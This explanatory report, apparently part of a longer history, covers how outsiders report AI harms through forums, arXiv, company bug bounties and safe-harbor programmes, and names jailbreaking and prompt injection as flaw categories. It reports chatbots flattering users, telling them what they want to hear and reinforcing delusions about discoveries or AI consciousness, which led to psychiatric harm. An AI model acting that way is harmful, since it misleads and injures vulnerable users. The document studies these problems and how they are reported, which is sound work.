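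Moderators also have to adjust the filter as the posts change. By early 2026 Raemon was seeing fewer posts announcing that a chatbot had awakened and more write-ups of machine-learning experiments that people had run with ChatGPT's help. These write-ups sounded plausible at a glance, and their authors often admitted to having no training in the field. The staff disagreed about whether a couple of them were genuine. An independent researcher with a real finding about a deployed system might submit something that looks very similar.

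### False discoveries and real injuries

Posts by people whom a chatbot has convinced that they have made a discovery are especially difficult to handle, because the claim can be false while the post is evidence of harm. For example, someone might write that ChatGPT has become conscious through their conversations and has chosen them to tell the world. A moderator can reasonably reject that claim. But if the person has stopped sleeping or quarrelled with their family over it, the chatbot may have harmed them, and the rejected post may be the first sign of that harm.

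Mills cites a Reddit commenter with no history of mental illness who had been treating a chatbot as conscious, as a sort of working hypothesis. Within about a week, the commenter had a psychotic episode that led to a stay in a mental health facility. Looking back, they recognised that they had asked leading questions and received leading answers. The report is useful because it gives a sequence of events and a possible mechanism that others can test. If the commenter had posted during the episode, the post might well have announced a conscious AI, and moderators would probably have deleted it.

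The moderators of r/accelerate, a Reddit community that favours faster AI development, quietly banned more than 100 people who believed they had made an incredible discovery or had created or become a god. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* reports that one of the moderators announced the bans in 2025 and blamed chatbots for flattering people with unstable personalities. The moderators dismissed the users' claims about AI, but they also used the banned users as evidence for a finding of their own from outside academia.

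A forum's rejections can therefore be useful evidence. LessWrong's rise from less than one such post a day to about 8 suggested that something had changed in how people and chatbots were interacting, but it couldn't show how common the problem was. When a user asked several chatbots where to publish this kind of material, all of them suggested LessWrong, so the site was probably receiving far more than its share.

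Mills wrote the guide in response to Raemon's request for a page that could talk these authors out of their belief. It explains that developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and that the models become very good at inferring what a particular user wants to hear. An idea written up with such a chatbot reads the same whether it is valuable or worthless. Experienced readers have seen dozens of worthless ones, so they stop reading at the first signs of AI style.

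The pseudonymous eggsyntax (2025), in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, argued by contrast that AI involvement is no reason to dismiss an idea. eggsyntax advises authors to submit their work to a fresh chatbot without revealing that it is theirs, and then to design an experiment that could prove them wrong. Mills has little faith in chatbots as judges, but eggsyntax thinks their first answer is useful as long as the author doesn't argue with it. Both guides are about ideas, however. Someone who has been harmed needs to save the conversation and write down what happened, and an experiment or a chatbot's opinion can't replace that record.

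Twice in one week in 2026, LessWrong received a new kind of post, in which a newcomer wrote that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had said it needed to talk to its creators and had asked for the newcomer's help. Raemon still thought this was role-play, but felt worse about turning these people away, because they seemed worried and wanted to do the right thing. Raemon also thought such a message might one day be genuine. A commenter proposed a separate website where researchers could study these posts together, but Raemon feared that the posters would reinforce each other's misunderstandings there. A moderator could instead reject the post and ask for the chat log. This would preserve the evidence without spreading the claim, but it would help only if someone had time to read the log.

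### The complaints about Claude in 2025

When a product has many users, forums may receive thousands of reports that something is wrong, with no proof of what it is. In August and early September 2025, many people complained online that Claude had got worse. Some accused Anthropic of secretly running a cheaper version. Others replied that the complainers were writing poor prompts or had stopped being impressed. On r/ClaudeAI, a large Reddit community for Claude users, moderators directed complaints about performance into a single running thread. This kept the front page usable and grouped reports from the same week, but readers could miss a precise report among hundreds of angry ones.

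In September Anthropic published an account of three bugs in the systems that run Claude. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another could put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third sometimes excluded the most likely next word from the model's choices. The bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so users' reports seemed to contradict one another. Anthropic's tests had not caught the decline in quality. The company denied that it ever lowers quality to cope with demand.

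This was a quality fault, less serious than an injury like Ruth's. The people who complained were right that something had gone wrong, but according to Anthropic, those who suspected deliberate cost-cutting were wrong about the cause. Outsiders have to take much of that account on trust, because only the company has the full records. The account also doesn't show that every complaint was justified, since the bugs affected only some requests and chatbots also give bad answers when nothing is broken.

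A real fault can be hard to spot among such complaints. Suppose a chatbot has a million users and 1% of them, or 10,000 people, complain in an ordinary week. Then a bug leads another 4,000 people to complain. The total rises by 40%, which is good reason to investigate, but the bug accounts for only 29% of the complaints. A moderator who picks one complaint at random and can't reproduce it has learned almost nothing about whether the bug exists.

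A widely shared post about the chatbot's decline could also add 4,000 complaints without any bug. To distinguish a bug from publicity, moderators of a complaints thread need to ask for the details that belong in any test record, especially the date and the app or service. If stray characters start appearing on one service on one day, an engineer can look for what changed there, whereas publicity would tend to increase complaints about every version at once.

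## Preprint servers: who may post a paper

Someone whose forum post gets no attention can write the finding up as a research paper. The obvious place to post a paper on AI is arXiv, a free site that has carried papers in physics, mathematics and computer science since the 1990s. Many AI results appear there long before a journal publishes them, and some never appear anywhere else. ArXiv screens submissions but does not peer-review them, and it has tightened its screening several times since October 2025.

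### A minute per paper

Hundreds of volunteer moderators at arXiv, all subject specialists, check that each paper belongs in its category, has the form of a scholarly article and is likely to interest professional researchers. According to *Volunteer Moderators*, arXiv's description of the job, they "are not referees", and screening 10 papers takes about 10 minutes. If a paper looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and it goes online. In about a minute per paper, a moderator can see that it has a method, results and a reference list, but can't open a hundred chat logs and count the bad answers.

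arXiv typically refuses some kinds of writing, however accurate they are. *Policies for specific content types* lists news items, opinion pieces, information about political causes and very short work. Journalists, campaigners and users would most naturally report a harm in one of these forms.

Authors can appeal a rejection by arXiv, and most appeals take two weeks or less. But according to *Appealing a moderation decision*, arXiv gives no detailed feedback and sometimes won't consider an appeal until a journal has accepted the paper. Moderators also keep submissions confidential, so outsiders can't search the rejected papers for good ones the way LessWrong readers can search that site's rejected submissions.

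Preprint moderators have little time, so they use proxies for quality. *Does it feel like a scientific paper?*, a study based on interviews with 14 people who help run preprint servers, found that moderators often relied on cues such as an article's format or its authors' affiliations. The interviewees insisted that moderation was different from peer review, but they often used similar criteria to decide what counted as science.

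Even so, readers tend to trust a paper on arXiv more than a blog post with the same contents, because it looks like a journal article, has a permanent address, and appears alongside work from leading laboratories. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) quotes Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, as saying that in computer science and AI a complete paper on arXiv "can itself be a status-conferring accomplishment". This is one specialist's judgement rather than a measurement of what readers believe. Some extra trust is reasonable, since a specialist has at least glanced at the paper, but a reporter who treats the posting as confirmation of the result is mistaken, because arXiv does not check results before posting them.

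### What changed between October 2025 and May 2026

In October 2025 arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* that its computer science section would consider review articles, which summarise existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view, only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Authors have to send proof. ArXiv had never officially accepted either type, but moderators had let some in at their discretion. By 2025 hundreds of review articles were arriving every month. In a press release quoted by 404 Media, arXiv blamed language models for making such papers "fast and easy to write". The Decoder reported that ordinary research papers are exempt, including those on the social effects of technology. 404 Media corrected its first version, which gave the impression that arXiv was refusing any computer science paper still under peer review.

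arXiv next changed its endorsement rule, which requires an established author to vouch for a newcomer to a subject area. Until 21 January 2026, newcomers with an email address from a university or research institute could usually skip this step. Since then they have needed an endorser too, unless they have already posted in the same section. Ralph Wijers, then chair of arXiv's editorial council, said the aim was "mostly to try and discourage very junior, unskilled people" from submitting rubbish (Library Learning Space, 2026). He added that a large fraction of the fraudulent submissions were AI-generated.

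An endorser must have posted several papers in the field in recent years. They should know the newcomer or look at the paper, but they needn't read it closely or check that it is correct. *Math Endorsement*, arXiv's guidance for mathematicians, recommends that newcomers ask someone they know personally, such as a thesis adviser. Otherwise, newcomers can find related papers on arXiv, click a link that shows which authors may endorse, and write to them, though not to large numbers at once.

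In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI output that they clearly haven't checked. The evidence has to be "incontrovertible". Dietterich's examples, which 404 Media reproduced, were invented references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an instruction to replace the numbers in a table with real ones. A moderator has to document the evidence and a section chair has to confirm it before arXiv imposes the ban. The author can then appeal, which according to heise online means at least one more review.

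Dietterich said that after a ban, authors would need to have any paper peer-reviewed before posting it on arXiv. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a milder practice to CERN Courier (2026) in July. He said the requirement applies only to some authors, depending on why arXiv suspended them, and typically lapses after three peer-reviewed papers. He also said that arXiv uses an algorithm to detect suspect papers, that readers can report those it misses, and that all co-authors normally share responsibility for a paper's contents.

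### A journalist, a support group and an independent researcher

Suppose that three outsiders want to write about pharmacy chatbots like the one that recommended ibuprofen to Ruth, the invented kidney patient.

Marta, a journalist, has asked the chatbots of 12 pharmacy chains the same 50 questions and saved every answer. Her audit is ordinary research, so the October rule doesn't apply. Moderators would probably refuse her newspaper article, but she can write a separate paper with her method, error rates and a comparison with earlier work. Her difficulty is getting an endorsement, because she has no thesis adviser to ask and will probably have to write to strangers whose papers she cites. A clear account of her method may persuade one of them, though they don't have to reply.

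A kidney patients' support group has collected 30 accounts from members who took a chatbot's advice and became ill. A paper that described how the group found the cases, what each log contained and what the doctors concluded might pass as research. If it also called for a ban on medical chatbots, moderators could treat it as material for a political cause. They could also decide that medical cases don't fit any of arXiv's subject areas. The group should consider privacy before submitting, because arXiv keeps announced papers permanently and will consider removing one only if the submitter had no legal right to license it. A member who regretted sharing a medical history could not simply have it deleted.

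Tom, an independent researcher, has written a position paper arguing that no shop should let a chatbot recommend medicines. He faces the strictest treatment, because arXiv won't consider the paper until it has passed peer review, and even then he may need an endorser. Peer review is a better credential than an arXiv posting, so he mainly loses time. He could instead run an experiment and put his argument in the discussion section, which would make the paper ordinary research and would often improve it. But some arguments, such as a case that companies are measuring the wrong thing, don't depend on new data, and an experiment added to satisfy a moderator wouldn't strengthen them.

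If the chatbot's maker has posted its own safety study on arXiv, Tom could also submit a comment on it. ArXiv accepts comments on papers it hosts, and a comment need not be a complete paper. The original authors may post a reply.

All three have to be careful with chatbots. If a volunteer in the support group asks one to tidy the reference list and it adds a paper that doesn't exist, everyone who signed could face a year's ban, even if all 30 cases are genuine.

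### The evidence behind the rules

Submissions to arXiv rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026) in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. At a minute each, screening the September 2026 submissions would take moderators about 670 hours. Hundreds of volunteers can manage that, but doubtful papers take far longer, and Sigurðsson said that the number arXiv holds back for closer review has risen even faster than the rejection rate.

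The best evidence that unchecked AI text is getting into the literature comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They searched large academic databases for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references can't be found this way because they contain misprints or cite obscure sources, so the researchers counted as invented only the excess over the failure rate from before chatbots became common. This method gives a total but doesn't show which references are false. They estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025 by projecting from data up to August.

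News coverage has placed all of these invented references on four preprint servers, but one of the four collections, PubMed Central, consists of published journal articles. In August 2025 it accounted for nearly two thirds of the estimated total. Invented references made up 0.27% of all references there, compared with 0.39% on arXiv. A separate *Lancet* study, described by The Next Web, found at least one invented reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and in one of every 458 in 2025. Journals therefore have the same problem. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 preprints from bioRxiv, a biology server, into journals and found that 85% of the invented references were still there. Peer review may improve papers in other ways, but the October rule can't guarantee that anyone has checked the references.

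The study partly supports arXiv's suspicion of newcomers. On arXiv, papers with invented references had last-named authors, often the senior ones, who had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than their counterparts on comparable papers. Authors working alone or in small teams also had higher rates of invented references. But the researchers compared authors by publication record and team size, not by whether they worked at a university, so a careful journalist would count as inexperienced along with a careless graduate student.

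Moderation caught some invented references even before the new rules. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 papers that arXiv had rejected and found invented references at 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. Because arXiv accepts far more papers than it rejects, about 79% of the invented references still got through. The researchers didn't assess whether the rejected papers had sound results, so their figures don't measure how often arXiv turns away a true finding. Their data end in August 2025, before the new rules, so they help explain why arXiv was worried but can't be used to judge whether the rules work.

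The ban is the closest of the three rules to a check of the paper itself. Anyone can check whether a reference exists, whoever the author is. Dietterich's conclusion, that "we can't trust anything in the paper", is a sensible default for a moderator with little time. It is too strong for someone assessing a particular harm, because an author can be careless with a bibliography and still have genuine chat logs. Richardson doubts that arXiv can apply the ban consistently, since staff would have to judge thousands of papers a year and then hear the appeals. If they punish only a few, careless authors will have little reason to change.

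### Objections from outside

Endorsement draws the most direct complaint from independent researchers, because it depends on whom an author knows. In *Open Letter* (2026), one such researcher published an exchange with arXiv's support staff from 11 to 16 January. The researcher disclosed a disability and asked for help meeting the requirement. Staff replied that "we cannot make exceptions" and that they kept no list of endorsers beyond what the site shows. The researcher believes this breaches American disability law, and had proposed that arXiv hold papers without endorsers in a provisional state until its own staff reviewed them. This would be fairer to authors who don't know an endorser, but most of the work would fall to arXiv's staff, who are already overloaded.

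That exchange ended five days before the new rule took effect, so people without an institutional address already needed an endorser. The January rule extended the requirement to newcomers at universities, most of whom can ask a colleague. The formal requirement is unchanged for Marta and Tom, but they may now be competing with those newcomers for the same endorsers' attention.

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has also limited everyone to two new submissions a month, including rejected papers, as a stopgap while it improves its tools. Avasthi (2026), a biologist who campaigns for open science, objects to the limit and points out that a paper mill, a business that sells fake papers, can rotate its submitters, because only the person who clicks "submit" uses up an allowance. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions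 that October, but one month is too short to show whether the limit works. Few outsiders have even two papers a month to post.

Avasthi would prefer arXiv to fast-track papers that include their raw data, code and version history, and to have machines check whether the results follow from them. Marta would do well under this system because she saved every answer. But the system would be weaker for chatbot evidence than for most laboratory work, because a chat log is plain text that anyone can invent in a few minutes.

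### Other ways to publish

The simplest way to get past the endorsement requirement is to find an academic co-author who already posts in the field and can submit the paper. The outsider also gains a colleague who can catch mistakes and has a reputation to lose, much as Anne Anderson did with the Harvard biostatisticians in Woburn. The interview study suggests that the co-author's affiliation may also reassure moderators, whether or not the co-author has checked anything. Later in this history, clinical researchers publish data that a support group collected. However, a co-author can't exempt Tom's position paper from the October rule, and academics have reason to be wary of strangers' work because they could share a ban. The outsider may also need help again with the next paper. In mathematics, arXiv automatically endorses people who have co-authored a paper there only if they also have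 an institutional email address.

Other repositories have looser requirements. Under its *Moderation Policy*, the social science server SocArXiv accepts original research, as well as essays and critiques that engage with research. Its moderators aim to post papers within three days and don't peer review them. Tom's paper would suit SocArXiv better than arXiv. Universities also run repositories, usually for their own members. Staff at the Stanford Digital Repository recommended it to computer scientists affected by the October rule, but that option helps only those at Stanford.

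The open letter's author posted it on Zenodo, a general repository run by the physics laboratory CERN. The record has a publication date, a version number and a checksum, a short code calculated from the file that lets readers confirm their copy matches the one posted. This is valuable for a set of chat logs because it shows that nobody has edited them since that date, though it doesn't show that they were genuine to begin with. A Zenodo page by itself is also no evidence that any specialist has read the work.

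Posting on a personal website is quickest and leaves the author free to argue, campaign and correct mistakes. But it gives readers the least reassurance, since the owner can change or delete a page without leaving a trace. That matters less if the logs are already on Zenodo. Marta could publish her story in the newspaper, put her method on her own site and link both to the deposited files. Another tester could then repeat her 50 questions without waiting for arXiv to accept a paper.

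## Reporting a harm to the company, and the risks of testing its system

The company behind an AI system can check a report better than anyone else, because it holds the original conversations and knows which version of the system produced them. It also has the most to lose if the report is true, and it decides which reports its staff will examine.

### Finding the right channel

Ruth, the invented kidney patient whose pharmacy's chatbot recommended ibuprofen, first has to work out whom to tell. The pharmacy chain runs the chatbot, but another company probably built the model it uses, and the website doesn't name that company. The fault could lie in the pharmacy's instructions to the model or in the model itself.

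Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the reporting policies of 264 companies that build AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reports. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays for valid reports of faults. About 16% accepted reports without paying, and the rest gave little more than an email address. Among companies that build models, only 8% lacked a channel. The study left out businesses that only install a chatbot on their website, as Ruth's pharmacy did, so it doesn't show how many of those would take a report.

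A large developer may have several channels for reporting harms, and people struggle to choose between them. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws in *FLARE-AI*, including systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, or couldn't tell which one suited a particular flaw. A user with no technical background is more likely to write to customer support, as Allan Brooks did after ChatGPT had encouraged his belief in a false mathematical discovery.

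Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. Nine offer a way to make a report public, and eight share reports or coordinate with other organisations. OpenAI's form for harmful content, which would suit Ruth best if OpenAI had built the model, has none of these features.

### Why security programmes turn away harms to people

Most company channels for reporting harms grew out of computer security, and their rules on scope still reflect that. Piao and colleagues counted how often company policies accepted or excluded particular AI flaws.

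| Kind of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond a user's permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Copying the model itself | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (planted text hijacks the system) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (a user gets round the model's safeguards) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (the model makes something up) | 1 | 6 |

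Companies almost always accept reports of stolen data or a stolen model. They are much less likely to accept reports about what the model tells people, although most of the public AI incidents that Piao and colleagues examined were of that kind.

A typical security fault is easy to confirm. If Tom, the independent researcher, could read other customers' prescriptions by changing a number in the pharmacy's web address, an engineer could reproduce the fault in a minute, fix it and check that the fix worked. Ruth asked the chatbot an ordinary question, and the answer was dangerous only because of her kidneys. Nobody attacked or broke into the system. The chatbot doesn't give that answer every time, and retraining the model to avoid it may change other answers. Someone doing triage, the first sorting of incoming reports, may look for a broken security rule, find none and close the report.

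Eight companies cited a lack of demonstrable impact as a reason for excluding AI flaws, seven regarded the behaviour as expected, five wanted faults that staff could reproduce, and two said they couldn't patch the problem. These may be fair grounds for refusing to pay a bounty, but expected behaviour that nobody knows how to patch can still badly hurt someone.

Some companies send such reports elsewhere. Anthropic's (2026) policy on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, excluded "content issues with model prompts and responses" but gave an email address for jailbreaks and other safety concerns. Anthropic moved the programme to a new bounty in May 2026. According to SecurityWeek, Google excluded jailbreaks and other content problems from its bounty for AI faults because it considered a bounty the wrong format for them, but it still encouraged people to report them.

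OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for risks that don't count as security faults. It mainly covers AI agents that take harmful actions, leaks of OpenAI's own information and ways around account restrictions. Jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI may also reward other flaws, case by case, if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy. Ruth's report might qualify because she has a hospital record and could suggest that the chatbot ask about kidney disease before it names a painkiller.

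### From evidence to an answer

The forms in the FLARE-AI survey range from seven fields, on OpenAI's security form, to 53, on one run by MITRE, a non-profit that does security research for the US government. A long form helps staff investigate but discourages people from reporting. Developers also need to know the model's version, the access route and the user's location, but most forms have only a field for the model's name or a box for other details. The name "Claude", for example, covers several versions and modes, which people reach through Anthropic's website, its API or another company's product.

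Several developers also asked for a way to identify the session, so that staff could find the original conversation in their logs. In Ruth's case, the log would be better evidence than the result of asking her question again.

Staff who can't find the log have to try the question themselves, and a few good answers would be weak evidence against the report. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, their summary of a 2025 proposal by 34 authors, Longpre and Appel recommend that reports include how often the bad output appears. Staff would then know roughly how many tries to make. OpenAI sets a minimum rate for one kind of flaw, requiring attacks that hijack someone's AI agent to work at least half the time. This threshold helps staff concentrate on reliable attacks, but if a company applied it to medical advice, Ruth's report would not qualify, because a volunteer got the bad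 answer in only 14 of 100 tries.

The finder may not know when to expect a reply. Among policies that mention AI flaws, 65% give a timetable for responding, compared with 31% of policies that don't mention them. Anthropic's policy promised to acknowledge reports within three business days.

A rejection often shows only that the report didn't fit the bounty programme. Under Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, for instance, an issue that Google already knew about earned no reward, so staff could turn down a report they knew to be true. A paid bounty is better evidence that a fault is real, because staff have usually reproduced it, but it doesn't show how many people the fault has harmed.

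Security programmes also ask finders to keep a fault secret while the company fixes it, usually for up to 90 days. In its policy, Anthropic affirmed researchers' right to publish but asked them to wait for its written notice, and it set no date after which they could publish without that notice. Secrecy makes sense when publication would show criminals how to break in. A warning about ibuprofen would protect other kidney patients without helping attackers, so Ruth has good reason to post it while she waits for an answer.

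### One report for many recipients

A flaw in one model often exists in others, but the survey found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Anthropic told finders in its policy to report separately to each affected organisation. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in the forms to notify a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

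Their answer is FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool. In the summer of 2025 the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted more detail. Academics pointed out that a fault such as flattery can look minor in one conversation but do serious damage across society, so the team added separate questions about severity for individuals and for society. The experts came mostly from universities, technology companies and security or policy bodies. None came from patients' groups or news organisations, so the form may suit researchers better than people like Ruth.

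The form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool does not accept the report and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The other two answers determine which questions come next. The form requires only six items: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of impact and the time. People can leave out their contact details, and those who want to add more can fill in up to 30 fields.

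The reporter can download the finished report without leaving a copy on the server, or choose which developers, security bodies and databases receive it. When the tool launched on 1 July 2026, delivery only partly worked, and just a few organisations had agreed to receive reports. Security researchers had tried early versions on real flaws, but Longpre, Zhu and colleagues had yet to measure whether the tool leads to more reports or quicker fixes. The tool sorts reports without testing them, so a false one could reach a dozen organisations as easily as a true one. If each recipient assumes that another has checked the report, they could take its neat format and long list of recipients as signs that it is true.

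### What testers risk

Ruth broke no rule by asking about a painkiller. Tom takes a greater risk if he writes a program to send thousands of questions or tries to get past the chatbot's safeguards. Longpre and Appel point out that terms of service may forbid automated data collection. Usage policies often forbid the outputs that a safety tester is trying to produce. A company could close Tom's account or sue him.

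In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) studied the rules of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), none gave outside testers comprehensive protection. Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research. One artist found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. Such suspensions can soon cost a tester hundreds of dollars in lost fees.

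A company in the United States might also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, or under a section of copyright law that forbids breaking digital locks. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not charge people for good-faith security research. But that policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research, as HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The policy also restrains only prosecutors, so companies can still sue.

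The reprisals against AI researchers described in the 2024 study were suspensions, not lawsuits. The study's researchers relied partly on informal conversations with colleagues and withheld most details to protect people's identities. Their evidence shows why testers are afraid, but not how often companies punish them. They warn that fear may still lead testers to choose milder tests over the ones that matter most, or to share results only with close contacts.

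### Why companies set limits

Privacy is one reason to limit testing. A tester who gets a chatbot to reveal another customer's messages has exposed that customer, whatever the motive. Anthropic therefore told researchers in its policy to do no more than they needed to prove a fault, keep none of the data and report anything they saw by accident.

Companies also worry about misuse, because a tester's request for weapon instructions looks the same as a terrorist's. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, reply that testing adds no risk, since foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway, and that legal protection would cover only people who follow strict rules. The point about rules is persuasive for lawsuits, because a court can examine afterwards what the tester did, but weaker for account bans, since a company often has to act before it knows what a user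 intends. The claim of no added risk goes too far, because a published attack can help people who would never have found it.

The volume of reports is another problem. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and one in 10,000 sends a report each week. Spending ten minutes on each of those 10,000 reports would take about 42 full-time staff. AI adds to the load, and Anthropic warned in its policy that staff might close false or purely theoretical reports that an AI had written. Security researchers told the FLARE-AI team that near-identical reports could flood its system too. A company can reasonably respond by grouping similar reports and asking for evidence. But if it has no channel for reporting harmful answers, it loses the chance to notice a sudden rise in similar complaints.

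Legal caution also plays a part. According to Klyman and colleagues, several companies have indicated they won't change their policies until the government makes them.

### Promises not to sue or ban

A safe harbor is a promise not to sue or ban people who test a system in good faith under stated rules. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed making these two separate promises, because a company can ban a tester without suing. They also objected to letting the company alone decide who acted in good faith, as Meta's and Anthropic's policies did. Anthropic's policy still allowed this in 2026.

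OpenAI widened its safe harbor after reading a draft of the paper. The new wording covered "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", which could leave Tom's safety tests unprotected because he has no university post. The paper also proposes that universities and non-profits vouch for testers in advance, which could disadvantage Tom because he would have to find someone willing to vouch for him, as with endorsement at arXiv. The alternative, an independent appeal after a suspension, would suit him better, though he would have no access while he waited for a decision.

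Under the 2025 proposal, a company would take legal action against a tester only if it had evidence that the tester had broken its rules. A new coordination centre would pass flaw reports to every company affected. Farid Johnson, policy director of the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, notes that the proposal also urges governments buying AI to favour systems that outsiders have evaluated. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a report from January 2026, argues that developers needn't wait for a law and recommends that they publish permission to test, set up channels for reporting a wide range of harms and promise not to retaliate.

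That same month HackerOne (2026) offered its customers a standard safe harbor for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take no legal action over it, waive some restrictions in their terms and support the tester if someone else sues. It covers only systems the adopter owns or controls. If the model's developer adopted it but the pharmacy did not, Tom could still be at risk when he tested the pharmacy's chatbot. The announcement does not mention account bans.

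HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor, which covers ordinary security research, by default in new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. The launch announcement names customers including Anthropic and Uber but doesn't identify any company that had adopted the AI safe harbor. Before he starts, Tom therefore has to check each company's HackerOne page for the badge that adopters display. HackerOne notes that adoption doesn't change which systems are in scope. It also advises that a company shouldn't be the only judge of good faith, but Anthropic's former programme carried the older safe harbor's badge while its own policy reserved that judgment to Anthropic.

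### A lawsuit and visa bans

X Corp, owner of the social network X, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in July 2023. CCDH, a campaign group that has also tested chatbots, had criticised X for leaving up what the group considered disinformation. X argued that CCDH had broken the site's terms of service by scraping it, a method that many AI auditors also use. X also accused the group of running a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers, according to Kolodny, in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*.

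X had an understandable interest in controlling automated access to its users' posts. The Knight Institute and three civil-liberties organisations argued in a court brief that companies shouldn't use contract claims to punish criticism or to recover losses that come only from a damaged reputation. On 25 March 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed the suit, writing that the "case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X said it would appeal. The ruling is encouraging for testers, but CCDH had spent eight months defending itself, and the judge did not decide whether its findings were correct.

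A company may also be able to sue in another country. X sued Media Matters, an American watchdog, for defamation in Ireland, and a California judge ordered X to stop pursuing the case. Varona (2025) reports in *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules* that an appeals court lifted that order in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long to object.

That same month, on 23 December, the US State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans, including CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, and Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of organising efforts to make American platforms censor opinions they disliked. The campaigners replied that the government was itself punishing speech. The accusation of coercion is stronger against Breton, who helped shape a law that lets regulators fine platforms, than against CCDH,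 which could only publish its findings and urge others to act. Ahmed, a permanent resident of the United States, sued, and on 25 December a federal judge in New York temporarily barred the government from detaining or deporting him. A company's safe harbor would not have protected him, because it binds only the company that offers it.

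## How companies answer in public, and when their objections hold

A company that learns of a damaging finding is far more likely to issue a statement than to sue. The statement may refute the finding, limit it to certain conditions, or seem to address it without doing so. Readers can seldom tell which from the wording alone.

### What companies do after an incident

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) traced what followed 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC repository, a volunteer-run public record of AI controversies. In 51% of the incidents, the party responsible made a public statement. Design changes followed in 11%, compensation in 6% and the withdrawal of a product or feature in 4%. AI companies began legal action in fewer than 1%.

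A statement in this count can be an apology, a promise, a justification or a denial. Air Canada admitted that its chatbot had misinformed a customer, and it promised an update. The start-up Moodbeam, which critics accused of monitoring workers' emotions, defended its product as a way to support remote staff. The 51% includes both responses, so it doesn't measure how often companies dispute a finding.

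A stricter definition of a response gives a much lower figure. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in another collection, the AI Incident Database, and found official responses to only 48 (5%). The database's editors count a response only if it comes from someone allegedly responsible for the system and directly acknowledges the incident, and they began labelling responses only in 2023. These limits probably explain much of the gap between 5% and 51%. The paper also found tentative signs that organisations harmed by AI get fuller responses than individual users do, such as a formal investigation rather than a blog post.

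Outright denial is harder to count. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,705 entries from three incident databases and sorted the reported responses in 6,893 of them. Only 288, about 4%, were labeled as denial or avoidance. That label covers only companies that publicly reject responsibility, deny the harm or refuse to act, and those whose silence or delay an article explicitly reports. It excludes companies that dispute technical details while fixing the problem and those that defend themselves in court.

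The true share is probably higher. Popchanovska and colleagues used one news article per entry, usually the first in the database's list, which may have been published before the company answered. They first had a language model, GPT-5-mini, list the steps taken in response to each incident, and it may not have counted a flat denial as a step. The model then chose labels using only the category names, without the detailed rules on what counts as denial. Popchanovska and colleagues also expect an undercount because the press rarely reports a company's silence.

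Xiao and colleagues gave more text to their model, GPT-4 Turbo, which read each incident's summary and the articles linked to it. It agreed with human coders on 87% of actions. That is accurate enough for the large percentages but not for the small ones. If the model wrongly reported a withdrawal in 2% of the incidents that had none, about 20 of the 47 withdrawals it reported would be false. Human coders also find such work difficult. When two people labelled 300 of Popchanovska and colleagues' entries, they chose identical sets of labels for only 27%.

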